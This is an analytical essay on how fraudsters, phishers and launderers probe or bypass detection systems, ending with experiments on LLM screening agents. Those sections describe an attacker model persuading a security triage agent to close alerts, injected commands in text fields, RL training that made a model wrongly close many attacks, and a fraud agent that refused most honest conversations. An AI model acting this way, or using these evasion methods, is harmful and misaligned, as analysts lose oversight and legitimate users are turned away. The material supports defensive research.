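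Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined 100 of the others to try to work out what had confused it. The company's name appeared in a different style on 25 pages, the logo was blurry on 23, and the phisher had cropped an image on 20. Some pages combined several changes. Phishers had known these tricks for decades, and none requires computing the detector's gradients.

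This sample supports only limited conclusions. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, call all 9,000 pages false negatives, meaning that the detector missed them, while Apruzzese and colleagues say only that the detector was uncertain. An attacker with a good surrogate would try to make pages that the detector confidently accepts, but such pages would not have gone to the experts and so would be missing from the sample.

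The researchers also had to infer each phisher's intentions from the finished page. A blurry logo may be a deliberate disguise or just a bad copy, and it could be the tenth version the phisher tried. The sample is therefore decent evidence that simple changes are common, but it can't rule out systematic probing. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might be computing gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

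#### Evidence from other phishing pages

A much larger collection also contains many simple tricks. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven systems on real phishing pages they gathered between 2021 and 2023. The full set had 451,514 pages. They examined 6,000 failures by hand and found pages with missing logos, logos in different colours and, in one case, Facebook's name in capital letters.

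The systems did much worse on these pages than on the curated collections used in earlier tests. Some failures happened because a company had redesigned its logo and the system had only the old version, not because of evasion. Phishers had little reason to test their pages against these systems, most of which came from published research. The other failures probably came from phishers' habits that work against many detectors, or from changes aimed at some other product.

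A change that gets a phishing page past a detector can also make the page easier for people to recognise. Yuan and colleagues showed 470 people screenshots of legitimate pages mixed with phishing pages, which were ordinary for half the participants and altered for the other half. Participants recognised the real altered pages from the commercial detector more often than ordinary phishing pages. They also recognised at least 83% of pages with added typos, but the researchers' three other alterations fooled people about as well as ordinary phishing. In Lowd and Meek's terms, the typos have a high adversarial cost because they make the page less useful to the phisher.

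These rates probably overstate how well people would do in daily life, because the participants knew the study was about phishing. The comparison with real altered pages is also based on only 28 pages, half of which imitated Google or AT&T.

Some attackers get past filters by keeping their campaigns small. In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies before employees recognised and reported them over a ten-month period. Most came from low-volume campaigns, which give automated systems few examples to learn from. An attacker can benefit from this without knowing anything about where a filter's limits lie.

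#### What the laboratory leaves out

Facebook's spam filter shows why a laboratory attack may not transfer to a real platform. Apruzzese and colleagues describe it as four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including long series of queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict can depend on several layers and doesn't arrive immediately, so a spammer may not know which part made an attack fail, or even that a model was involved.

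Research on attacks against machine learning has concentrated on deep learning. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 88 of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 covered such attacks or defences against them. Of those 88, 78 considered only deep learning, and just three gave any cost in dollars.

Counting queries also leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. For a criminal who earns nothing until the page works, the faster attack could easily be better, unless the extra queries use up many accounts.

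Later work hasn't changed the basic finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection systems, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that real intruders use gradients. Outsiders usually can't query intrusion detection systems.

### What practitioners have seen

People who run machine-learning systems report few attacks on them. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, including ten cybersecurity firms and two banks. Ten organisations said poisoning would hurt them most, six said theft of their model, and only two said inputs altered to fool it. One security analyst said that attacks on models looked "futuristic" and was much more worried about targeted phishing and ordinary malware.

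Most of these organisations probably wouldn't have noticed such an attack. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, a similar proportion.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described something the researchers counted as an attack on machine learning. Three of those five described evasion, and two of the three cases involved self-driving cars that may simply have made mistakes.

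The survey's clearest description of probing came in reply to a question about attacks that reveal a model's training data. One participant had seen users try out different comments to learn what triggered the spam and abuse filters, then share the results to help others avoid the filters. The participant evidently hadn't thought of this as the kind of attack covered by an earlier question. Surveys may undercount probing because practitioners see it as routine abuse.

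A later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 participants how many queries an outsider could make and compared their answers with the number that published attacks need.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Evasion papers that need this many | Model-copying papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
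| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

About 70% of the systems that outsiders could query allowed either fewer than 100 queries or an unlimited number. Most published attacks need a number in between. They would fail against the systems with low limits unless the attacker could combine many accounts. Against the systems with no limit, saving queries is unnecessary.

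The survey covered all kinds of AI systems, and fewer than 5% of participants worked in finance or insurance. So it is better evidence about the general mismatch between research and practice than about how many queries a fraudster or spammer can make.

### Simple methods last while they work

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a real attacker chooses the cheapest strategy that achieves the goal. If so, optimised attacks may be rare only because most filters are still easy to beat without them. A company that sees only blurry logos today could still face optimised attacks later, and a stronger filter might make them worthwhile.

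Facebook's record partly supports this reply. Attackers kept asking people to paste harmful code into their browsers until Facebook blocked this well enough. They then switched to browser extensions, which the Facebook engineer describes as having "a lot more friction" because the victim has to install something. Spammers likewise took on the expense of hijacked computers only after rewording their messages stopped working.

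But none of these attackers is known to have moved on to using gradients or searching efficiently for the boundary. Instead, they bought more resources, found another channel or deceived their victims in a new way. Attackers on a large platform have many such alternatives to a precise search. The search makes more sense where the only way in is through a single screener that responds quickly, because the attacker has fewer alternatives and learns more from each attempt.

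## Payment fraud and money laundering

Card payments are well suited to probing because a single system responds almost immediately. Newcastle University's *Six seconds to hack a credit card* (2016) reports a usual wait of about two seconds. The response isn't always final, but a thief with many cards can still collect many responses in an afternoon.

Money launderers learn much less. A bank that suspects a customer of laundering files a suspicious-transaction report with the authorities, and the law generally forbids it to tell the customer. The payment often goes through and the account may stay open. The launderer has to rely on indirect signs, such as a question about where the money came from, a slow transfer or a letter closing the account. The letter may arrive months and hundreds of transactions later. If the launderer hears nothing, the bank may have noticed nothing, or investigators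 may be watching.

A fraudster can therefore risk testing a screening system, while a launderer has more reason to look for an institution that barely screens.

### Finding the stolen cards that still work

Card testing means trying many stolen cards, usually with small payments, to see which still work. A thief who buys a list of card numbers doesn't know which cards the banks have cancelled. *Protect yourself from card testing*, a guide from the payment processor Stripe, explains that testers use scripts to collect the card issuers' responses. They then make purchases with the working cards or resell them.

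Card testing is mostly a search for valid cards, which works differently from a search for a fraud detector's limit. A test on one card reveals almost nothing about the next, so a thief with a million card numbers has to test each one. A detector's limit is part of the screening system, so a payment on any card can help locate it, and a binary search can find it quickly. Stripe keeps its controls against card testing separate from its protection against the larger fraudulent payments that cardholders later dispute.

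The two searches overlap because a thief has to get past the screener to learn anything about the card. A refusal can mean the card is dead or the screener caught the test. Suppose a thief tests 1,000 cards, of which 300 still work, and the screener blocks a fixed share of all tests without giving a reason.

| Share of tests blocked | Working cards approved | Cards refused | Share of refused cards that work |
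|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 700 | 0% |
| 59% | 123 | 877 | 20% |
| 97% | 9 | 991 | 29% |

At 97%, a refused card is almost as likely to work as a card the thief never tested, so the thief learns almost nothing from a refusal.

The percentages in the table are Stripe's own. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview with a Stripe executive, reports that a new model raised the company's detection rate for card testing from 59% to 97%. The example assumes that these rates apply to each test separately. Outsiders would also find the rates hard to check. In an account of a wave of attacks in 2022, Stripe said that card networks don't label which transactions are card tests, so it had to develop its own labels. A model can look better than it is when its maker also decides what counts as a correct answer. A detection rate alone also doesn't show how many honest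 customers the model turns away.

Card testing can also make it easier to search for a detector's limit. Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* counted more than 142 million card records that criminals gave away in 2025, but a thief who wants to learn which payments a bank will accept needs cards that work. The thief can lose one of these cards with each refusal, as in Lunghi and colleagues' simulation, but can replace them by testing cards in bulk.

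### Guesses spread across many shops

A card network can sometimes detect an attack that no single merchant can. Ali, Arief and colleagues (2017), in *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?*, studied the payment pages of 400 leading online merchants. The sites asked for different card details, and each limited wrong guesses. An attacker could get around those limits by spreading guesses over many sites. Visa's network didn't detect this at the time, while Mastercard's centralised network detected it after a few attempts.

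Visa replied that the research did not account for its other layers of fraud prevention (Silicon Republic, 2016). That is a reasonable objection to any estimate of how much thieves could steal, since a bank can still refuse a purchase made with the right card details, but it doesn't address the finding that Visa failed to notice the guessing.

The difference between the two networks is an early, practical case for stateful detection. Each shop had only a few failed payments, and only a system that compared payments across shops could detect that they all involved the same card. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) describes newer models that look for coordinated attacks across the whole network. Linking accounts is a similar problem, as Stripe warned in 2026 that one fraudster may use stolen cards across several accounts to delay detection.

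### What the industry's figures measure

Companies that publish figures on card testing count very different things. Stripe's *The 2025 state of AI and fraud report* (2025) found that a quarter of the testing attacks the company blocked involved more than a million attempts against a single business. At the peak of the 2022 wave, Stripe blocked over 20 million attempts a day. *How card testing can reveal emerging fraud and cyber risks* (Baisden, 2026) reports that Mastercard has counted more than 5 million card-testing transactions, on cards from 192 countries, since its threat intelligence service began. Stripe blocked about four times as many in one day. Mastercard's service probably counts only tests it can trace to known criminal activity, so its total is a poor guide to how much testing happens.

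Recorded Future identified more than 1,350 merchants whose payment systems criminals used to test cards in 2025. It had not seen 94% of them before, which it takes as a sign that testers move to new merchants to avoid detection. That is plausible, though some may be new only to Recorded Future. The company also found 27 million card records on Telegram channels that offer card generation and testing. It says in its summary that these services helped "validate" the cards, but in the detailed section it says only that criminals exposed the cards during attempts to validate them, so it is unclear how many worked.

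Recorded Future recommends its own product first to all three groups of readers it advises. Mastercard has owned the company since late 2024 and sells a related service, so the two companies' figures don't independently confirm each other.

Enumeration is the automated guessing of card details through online payments. It overlaps with card testing, but the attacker may start without a stolen card. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) put the fraud that followed such attacks at about $1.1 billion in one year. It recorded 22% more enumerated transactions in the second half of 2024 than in the previous six months. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) covers the second half of 2025, when Visa blocked 13% more enumeration attacks and losses from enumeration were 16% lower than a year earlier.

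Visa treats this as clear evidence that its defences work. They may well do, but blocked attacks can also rise because there are more attacks. The losses are also hard to match to the period when the guessing took place. When Visa examined card data from two criminal shops, BidenCash and B1ack's Stash, it linked 85% to 93% of the accounts to enumeration attacks at least 12 months earlier. If that delay is typical, most of the losses in late 2025 began with guesses made in 2024 or before.

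Visa believes that criminals deliberately let stolen cards age until their owners stop paying attention. The delay may not be typical, however. Recorded Future reports that both shops gave away large databases as marketing, and a shop would probably give away its oldest cards first.

Fraud can also fall in one place because it has moved elsewhere. Visa itself warns of this. It now considers scams, in which the victim approves the payment, the fastest-growing threat to consumers.

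An operator faces the same uncertainty when its own alerts decline. *Threat Domain Partitioning and Sorted Rejection Labeling*, a paper by Yeh, Lee and Pan from the identity-checking company Persona, gives an invented example of a model that raises 950 correct alerts and 50 false ones. If most fraudsters then give up and the false alerts continue, the share of correct alerts can fall from 95% to below half, and the operator may withdraw the model that drove the fraudsters away. But the alerts would change in the same way if the fraudsters had learned to get past the model, so the operator needs other evidence, such as complaints from victims, to tell which has happened.

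### A payment firm's losses in January 2023

Public evidence that fraudsters found a flaw in a deployed detector is much rarer than evidence of card testing. The most detailed recent case comes from *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, a paper by Tan, Zhao and colleagues for the 2026 NDSS security conference. Several of them work at Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay. They studied a large, unnamed online payment firm. Attacks on the firm suddenly intensified after 1 January 2023, and its loss rate doubled that month. The firm's risk department concluded that fraudsters had discovered flaws in the detector and falsified transaction details to exploit them.

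The researchers trained a new defence and several other models on transactions from 7 October to 26 November 2022 and tested them on the next two months. An ordinary model faced few falsified transactions for the first 34 days but became much less accurate in January, so its training data had stayed useful for about five weeks.

It is less certain that probing caused the change. The diagnosis comes from the firm itself, and the paper doesn't explain how the fraudsters found the flaws. They could have bought the information from an insider. If most of the firm's customers were in China, ordinary spending may also have changed during the test period, which included the end of most Covid restrictions in December and the Lunar New Year in late January. A model trained in the autumn could have performed worse in those weeks even if no one had attacked it. The researchers also counted a transaction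 as fraudulent only if a user complained about it, so they treated unreported fraud as legitimate.

Tan and colleagues' defence works by making it less profitable to falsify details. Suppose that faking one detail, such as the age of an account, costs a fraudster $4 and brings in an extra $8 if the detector uses that detail. If the detector uses it half the time, the fraudster gains $4 on average and only breaks even. In general, the detector uses a feature with probability

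p = cost of faking the feature / gain from faking it,

or always, if faking costs more than it gains. Features that are expensive to fake therefore count more often. The firm's security experts sorted the real features into three cost groups, and the detector used them 90%, 85% and 65% of the time.

The complete system runs this model, which uses features at random, alongside an ordinary one that uses every feature. If the ordinary model classifies a transaction as fraudulent, the system does too. Otherwise, it compares the two models' scores. If they differ by an unusual amount, the system treats this as a sign that someone has faked a detail and uses the random-feature model's result.

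The defence raised the F1 score on the firm's transactions by about a quarter, from 0.534 to 0.666 with one type of model and from 0.550 to 0.683 with another. The abstract instead gives an improvement of 67.5%, which seems to be an average of the daily improvements. A few days on which the ordinary model scored very low can inflate such an average, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 counts as 300%.

After the firm began using the defence, the estimated cost to fraudsters rose by about 20% and daily attempts fell by 10% to 20%. The paper mentions these results only briefly and doesn't compare the firm with a similar one that kept its detector unchanged. It adds that regulators' data showed attackers moving to other payment platforms. If so, total fraud may have fallen by much less than the firm's own figures suggest.

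### The $10,000 reporting threshold

One limit is written into US law, so launderers don't need to probe for it. A bank must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000, and must add together transactions it knows one customer made on the same day. The report names the person who handled the cash, but it isn't an accusation, and the bank doesn't have to refuse the money. A person who tries to stay below the threshold to avoid the report is a gaming adversary in Gaikwad's sense.

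Since the government can't hide this limit, it punishes people for deliberately avoiding it. The offence, called structuring, includes splitting up a transaction to prevent a report, and causing a bank to omit a report or file a false one. It can apply even when the money is legal, but it depends on the person's purpose, so a shopkeeper whose daily takings happen to be below the threshold breaks no law by depositing them. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement later the same year.

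There seems to be no good public measure of how many deposits fall just below $10,000. A researcher with a bank's full records could look for an unusual cluster there by comparing the number of those deposits with the number of slightly smaller and larger ones. An ordinary deposit below $10,000 doesn't produce a cash report, so government records can't replace the bank's data. Government records do include smaller deposits that a bank found suspicious, so they partly reflect what banks look for.

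Even a clear cluster would be weak evidence of laundering. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of cases in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had seized money for suspected structuring. In about nine out of ten of those cases, the money appeared to come from a legal source. One case involved Terry Dehko, a Michigan grocer who made frequent deposits because his insurance covered only $10,000 in cash.

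The sample shows how badly a simple rule about deposits near the limit can work when nobody checks where the money came from. It doesn't show that nine out of ten people who structure deposits are honest, because investigators chose the cases, and people with legal businesses and bank accounts in their own names were easy to find. The IRS restricted such seizures in 2014, and Congress wrote limits into law in 2019.

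### Choosing the most permissive bank

The main launderer in the TD Bank case made suspicious cash deposits well above $10,000, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*. Bank employees omitted the launderer from the required reports. In the Department of Justice's *TD Bank N.A. plea agreement* (2025), the bank admitted conspiring to fail to file accurate cash reports, to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, and to launder money.

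The launderer, Da Ying Sze, moved about $474 million through TD Bank and gave its employees $57,000 in gift cards, according to Courthouse News. He said the bank had "by far the most permissive policies and procedures".

That remark implies that he had compared banks. Sze pleaded guilty to illegal transactions worth more than $653 million in total, so if this includes the TD Bank money, about $180 million went elsewhere. He may have compared the banks simply through doing business with them. He needed to know only which bank caused him the least trouble, not the limits of any bank's monitoring system.

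Account closures give a launderer clear feedback, but the launderer may be able to ignore them while someone inside the bank keeps helping. Willkie (2026), a law firm's summary of one such case, reports that a bank employee who pleaded guilty had processed about 1,680 bank cheques worth more than $92 million for Sze's network and received gift cards worth just over $11,000. He knew that the bank had closed several of the network's accounts for suspicious activity, and a colleague had warned him that the transactions looked like laundering.

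TD Bank's wider failures made probing largely unnecessary. The criminal charge from the Department of Justice (2024) describes an internal rule that budgets, including the anti-laundering budget, should not grow from year to year, and a failure to adapt monitoring that allowed three laundering networks to move over $670 million. According to the department's announcement of the plea, 92% of the bank's transaction volume went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. In the second of the three networks, a jewellery business moved nearly $120 million over two years before the bank reported it. If the business had taken the lack of response to mean that its transactions were passing the bank's checks, it would have been right for most of that time.

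This is stronger evidence than an ordinary accusation because the bank agreed in the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* that the account was true, although a bank negotiating a settlement has reasons not to dispute every detail. The case can't show how common such behaviour is, because prosecutors see only the launderers and banks that someone investigates.

Comparing banks is attractive to a launderer, who needs only one that is lax enough. If a launderer can approach 20 banks and each has a 5% chance of being lax enough, the chance that at least one will do is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Making one bank perfect lowers that chance only to 62%, while halving every bank's chance of being lax lowers it to 40%. These figures assume that the banks' weaknesses are independent, which may not be true in practice.

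### Pandemic loans and lenient lenders

Loan data can show this kind of clustering without relying on prosecutions. During the Covid pandemic, the US Paycheck Protection Program issued $793 billion in loans to businesses. Private lenders processed the applications for a fee, while the government guaranteed the loans and forgave those that met its conditions. A lender therefore earned money by approving applications and lost little if they were false.

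In *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (2023), John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Prateek Mahajan searched the records of the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) for signs of misreporting: unregistered businesses, several businesses at one home address, unusually high pay per employee, and job numbers that conflicted with another government programme. All these signs clustered at certain fintech lenders, which handle applications mainly online. Suspicious lending by fintech lenders in 2021 was four times its level at the start of the programme. The government forgave suspicious loans at about the same rate as others, so applicants seldom got a later signal that something was wrong.

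The increase is what one would expect if dishonest applicants gradually learned where to apply. But the researchers had data only on loans and could not observe how applicants chose between lenders. Other changes may also have contributed, since fintech lenders gained market share and the programme revised its rules for self-employed applicants in early 2021. Some signs of fraud also have innocent explanations. For example, two small businesses can legitimately share a home. However, seven further measures pointed to the same lenders, so innocent explanations are unlikely to account for most of the pattern.

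In a later paper, *Is Fraud Contagious?*, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan used data on Facebook friendships to study how the fraud spread. Areas with strong social ties to places where suspicious loans were common tended to have more such loans. Word of mouth is a believable explanation, because the useful information was easy to pass on. But friends often resemble each other, so some of these areas might have had high rates anyway.

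Someone planning a false pandemic loan application had an easier task than the applicants in Ghalme and colleagues' simulations, who had to guess a lender's secret rule. A business could get at most two of these loans, far too few to map a lender's limits, but a fraudster could learn from one friend's success which lender might not check applications.

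## Experiments on screening agents

Language models have made it much cheaper for a lender to read every application closely. A screening agent can also compare a customer's explanation with outside records, which conventional filters seldom do. Researchers have built several such agents but have tested few of them against anyone trying to get past them. The most detailed test was of a network security agent that reads alerts about possible break-ins.

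### Two agents for compliance staff

Banks check whether news reports link a customer to crime, a task called adverse media screening. A keyword search turns up many irrelevant pages, so someone has to read the results. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent that does this reading. It searches the web for the customer's name, downloads the first ten results and splits them into short passages. For each page, a language model reads the most relevant passages and gives three scores from 0 to 1: how likely the page is to describe this customer, how negative the description is, and how risky the reported activity is. It also writes a justification for each score. The model then uses all the scores and justifications to produce a final risk index, also between 0 and 1.

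The researchers tested three language models on four groups of people. Prominent computer scientists, the innocent group, had average scores of 0.015 to 0.029, while people under US sanctions averaged 0.73 to 0.86. The sanctioned group was probably an easy test, since a search for a sanctioned person is likely to find the sanctions notice. People on financial regulators' watchlists averaged less than 0.18. At most 36% of a group with that average can have scored 0.5 or more, so a bank with a threshold of 0.5 would have passed most of them.

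The agent can judge only what the search engine returns. Chernakov and colleagues list search engine optimisation, the practice of making chosen pages rank higher, among the influences they can't control. Someone with a bad record has a reason to influence the first ten results, but the researchers didn't test this.

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, start at a later stage, when a bank's monitoring software has already raised an alert about possible laundering. Their system recommends that staff dismiss the alert, keep watching the customer or escalate the case to an investigator. It works in four steps:

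1. The system gathers a small bundle of evidence, including the bank's policies, the customer's profile, the transactions behind the alert and similar past cases.
2. A language model makes a recommendation and cites an item from the bundle for each important claim. It must also list any evidence that is missing or points the other way.
3. A checking program confirms that the cited items exist and that the amounts and dates match them. If they don't, the model has to correct its answer.
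4. The system changes one important fact, for example by removing a payment to a risky recipient, and runs the model again. The recommendation and the reasons should change to match.

The fourth step is a counterfactual check. It can catch a model that cites impressive evidence but would have reached the same conclusion without it.

Torres and colleagues tested the system on synthetic data, mainly 20,000 alerts modelled on the records of the Danish bank Spar Nord. Based on their results, the table shows how each method would handle 100 truly suspicious alerts mixed in with ordinary ones.

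| Method | Suspicious alerts escalated | Ordinary alerts escalated by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 78 | 355 |
| Conventional model using totals and averages | 66 | 91 |
| Conventional model using links between accounts | 71 | 83 |
| Language model alone | 60 | 134 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 73 | 76 |
| Full system with counterfactual checks | 75 | 67 |

The full system's F1 score for escalation was 0.62. Its PR-AUC, which summarises how well it ranks suspicious alerts above ordinary ones across all thresholds, was 0.75 out of 1. Most of the improvement came from the retrieved evidence. Without it, the language model did worse than both conventional models. Adding the counterfactual checks raised the PR-AUC only from 0.71 to 0.75.

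These checks also produce a list of the facts that would reverse each recommendation. Gaikwad's tests of counterfactuals suggest that a launderer would find this list very useful. Torres and colleagues recommend that banks show it only to authorised analysts and log who reads it.

Both systems are research prototypes. Chernakov and colleagues have released theirs as open-source software, and Torres and colleagues hope to run theirs on real alerts without letting it affect decisions. Banks and platforms may already use similar agents, but no public account from 2026 seems to give a deployed agent's error rates or describe how people probed it.

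### A simulated company under attack

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a network security test that includes an adversary. The test simulated a company with 200 employees and 343 devices, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own systems. It included 26 types of attack, such as using a stolen login or stealing customer data, as well as innocent activity that looks similar, such as an engineer using emergency access during a real outage.

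Conventional software did most of the screening, reducing an average day's 422,509 recorded events to 4,732 warning signs and combining these into 85 alerts. A language model then read each alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background information such as an employee's role and usual working hours. It could call the alert malicious, harmless or in need of review. If it called an alert harmless with a stated confidence of at least 70%, the system closed the alert and no analyst saw it, which is the outcome an intruder wants.

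#### Results without an adversary

Canale used two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the stronger Gemini 4. In a two-day test with 73 attacks, the conventional software detected 39 and raised 32.7 false alarms a day. Flash-lite cut the false alarms to 2.7 a day and Gemini 4 to 3.3, reductions of about 90%.

But flash-lite also closed every alert about 17 (44%) of the 39 attacks that cheaper software had detected, and Gemini 4 did the same for 12 (31%). Analysts would therefore never have heard of these attacks, even though nobody was trying to mislead the models at this stage.

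The background information helped flash-lite, which passed 30% of all attacks on to an analyst with it and 21% without it. When flash-lite could look up further records itself, the share rose to 47%, but false alarms rose to 18.7 a day.

Canale then added a harness that let the model close an alert only if it reported at least 90% confidence and the conventional software hadn't scored the risk as very high. This caught six of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had missed, but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

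In a separate simulation, letting the model act on its own verdicts contained attacks faster but contained fewer of them. Automatic action contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, while human review of every alert contained 32 in a median of 28.7 minutes. About two of the 16 automatic actions each day hit innocent activity, such as an engineer dealing with an outage.

#### A reward for closing alerts

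Training can make a screening agent accept too many cases. Canale trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on labelled alerts and tested it on types of attack it had never seen. After one pass through the training examples, it wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about these attacks. Canale then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and the share rose in all six runs, to between 43% and 86%. A second pass through the original examples lowered the share to 13%.

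The reward may explain the increase. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an attack to review earned 0.5 points, and sending a false alarm to review earned nothing. If *p* is the probability that an alert is a real attack, the average rewards are

closing = (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*, and reviewing = 0.5*p*.

Closing an alert therefore earns more reward whenever *p* is below 0.4, even if the alert has a 35% chance of being an attack. When Canale made the penalty for closing an attack five times larger, one run improved and another got slightly worse, so the explanation is unproven.

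The trained models also gave their confidence as 90% in every answer because the training examples all contained that number. This made the harness's confidence requirement useless.

### An attacker who sees only the verdict

Canale first inserted fixed commands addressed to the model into text fields that an attacker could write to. This rarely worked. In the strongest version of the test, flash-lite closed one attack because of the commands but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and treated the commands as a sign of malice.

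An adaptive attacker did better. It was another language model, also flash-lite, which wrote text for the same kinds of fields, received only the verdict and tried again. The texts that succeeded offered a plausible innocent explanation for the activity instead of giving commands to the agent.

| | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the test | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any added text | 19 | 4 |
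| Left for the attacker to try | 27 | 24 |
| Closed on the first attempt | 6 (22%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within four attempts | 10 (37%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within eight attempts | 15 (56%) | Not tested |
| With a harness, within four attempts | 6 (22%) | 2 (8%) |
| With a harness, within eight attempts | 8 (30%) | Not tested |

Because the samples are small, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 72% for the measured 56%, and from 7% to 36% for Gemini 4's measured 17%. The stronger model did better mainly because it closed fewer attacks before anyone tried to persuade it.

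The attacker doesn't seem to have learned much from the verdicts. Against flash-lite, it succeeded on 22% of first attempts but only 7% to 8% of later ones, and against Gemini 4 no later attempt worked. The attacks that failed the first time were probably harder, which would hide some learning. But a refused explanation, unlike a refused amount, gives the attacker little hint of what to change.

Some of the successes may have been luck. In the test with fixed commands, about 10% of verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to the inserted text. If every small change to a case had an independent 10% chance of getting it closed, eight tries would succeed 57% of the time, almost exactly the adaptive attacker's rate. The higher success rate on first attempts suggests that the explanations mattered. To find out how much, Canale would have needed to compare these results with retries using meaningless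 text.

Flash-lite classified the case as malicious in 85% of attempts, and Gemini 4 did so in 81%, so an attacker would usually have left a series of flagged probes. These rates don't prove that the added text made a malicious verdict more likely, since some of the cases might have received the same verdict without it. The 227 texts the attacker wrote got only 19 attacks closed.

Practising on one model may help against another. Canale replayed the 227 texts on the small model trained with reinforcement learning, which was not used in the original test. Of the 34 attacks that had such texts, the model closed five with no added text and 11 with the best text for each. An attacker wouldn't know the best text in advance, though, and would still need several tries on the real system.

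#### When fixed rules decide first

The complete system that Canale recommends takes most decisions away from the model. Rare and severe warning signs and every alert with a very high risk score go straight to analysts. The model reads the rest, and the harness limits which alerts it can close. The conventional software also treats accounts and devices as suspicious if they are connected to a suspicious one, so a single attack usually raises several alerts.

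Across three simulated two-day periods with 209 attacks, the software detected 127. Fixed rules sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, so only 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It wrongly closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

The adaptive attacker then targeted seven of the 25 attacks, with up to four rounds for each. All seven stayed in the analysts' queue. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two, but other alerts remained, and the attacker couldn't add text to those. Canale had meant to include an eighth attack, but Gemini 4 closed its alert on a second reading, without any added text.

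Zero losses out of seven is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 35%. In three further simulated periods, Gemini 4 lost four attacks even though nobody was targeting it. The attacker was a small model with a limited budget, so a stronger attacker might do more damage.

The fixed rules also miss most attacks of types they were not tuned to detect. The complete system detected 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks (17%) of other types. An attacker with a new method would rarely need to persuade the language model, because the software would usually raise no alert for it to read.

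The simulation is also easier to defend than a real network. Every system keeps complete records that link neatly to people and devices. The conventional software found the intruders only once in real login data from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included a planned test intrusion, while keeping false alarms to ten a day. The simulated company also faces about 49 attacks a day, so attacks make up an unrealistically large share of what its analysts see.

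### Fraud attempts over several messages

A fraudster who talks to an agent can change approach after each reply. In *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes fraud harder to refuse. Their agent read up to four messages from a fraudster and, after each one, could refuse, ask a question or comply. The fraudster followed a fixed script in one version, while in the other a program rewrote each message after the first based on the agent's last action.

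The agent's score depended on how early it refused. A refusal after the first message scored 1, and each further message before a refusal lowered the score by 0.25. The average was 0.847 when the fraudster followed a fixed script and 0.838 when the fraudster adapted, so adapting barely helped.

However, the fraudster had little chance to adapt. The first message was the same in both versions, and the agent refused 62 of the 80 frauds immediately, so the fraudster could change anything in at most 18 conversations. The difference between the two scores amounts to three extra messages across all 80 conversations. The result reflects how obvious the opening messages were more than how an agent copes with a patient fraudster.

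Jiang and colleagues also gave the agent a summary of the sender, the organisation and any links to other cases, together with a risk score from a separate model. This raised the early-refusal score to between 0.94 and 0.98. But it also raised the share of honest conversations the agent refused, from 36% to between 84% and 89%.

In a closer look at one of the two language models the researchers used, the best version of the separate model gave fraudulent messages an average risk of 0.80 and honest ones 0.07. The agent still refused 87% to 89% of the honest conversations that came with these low scores, so the separate model's scoring was not the problem. The agent seems to have treated the mere presence of a risk report as a warning. When the researchers swapped the scores between frauds, its early refusals hardly changed.

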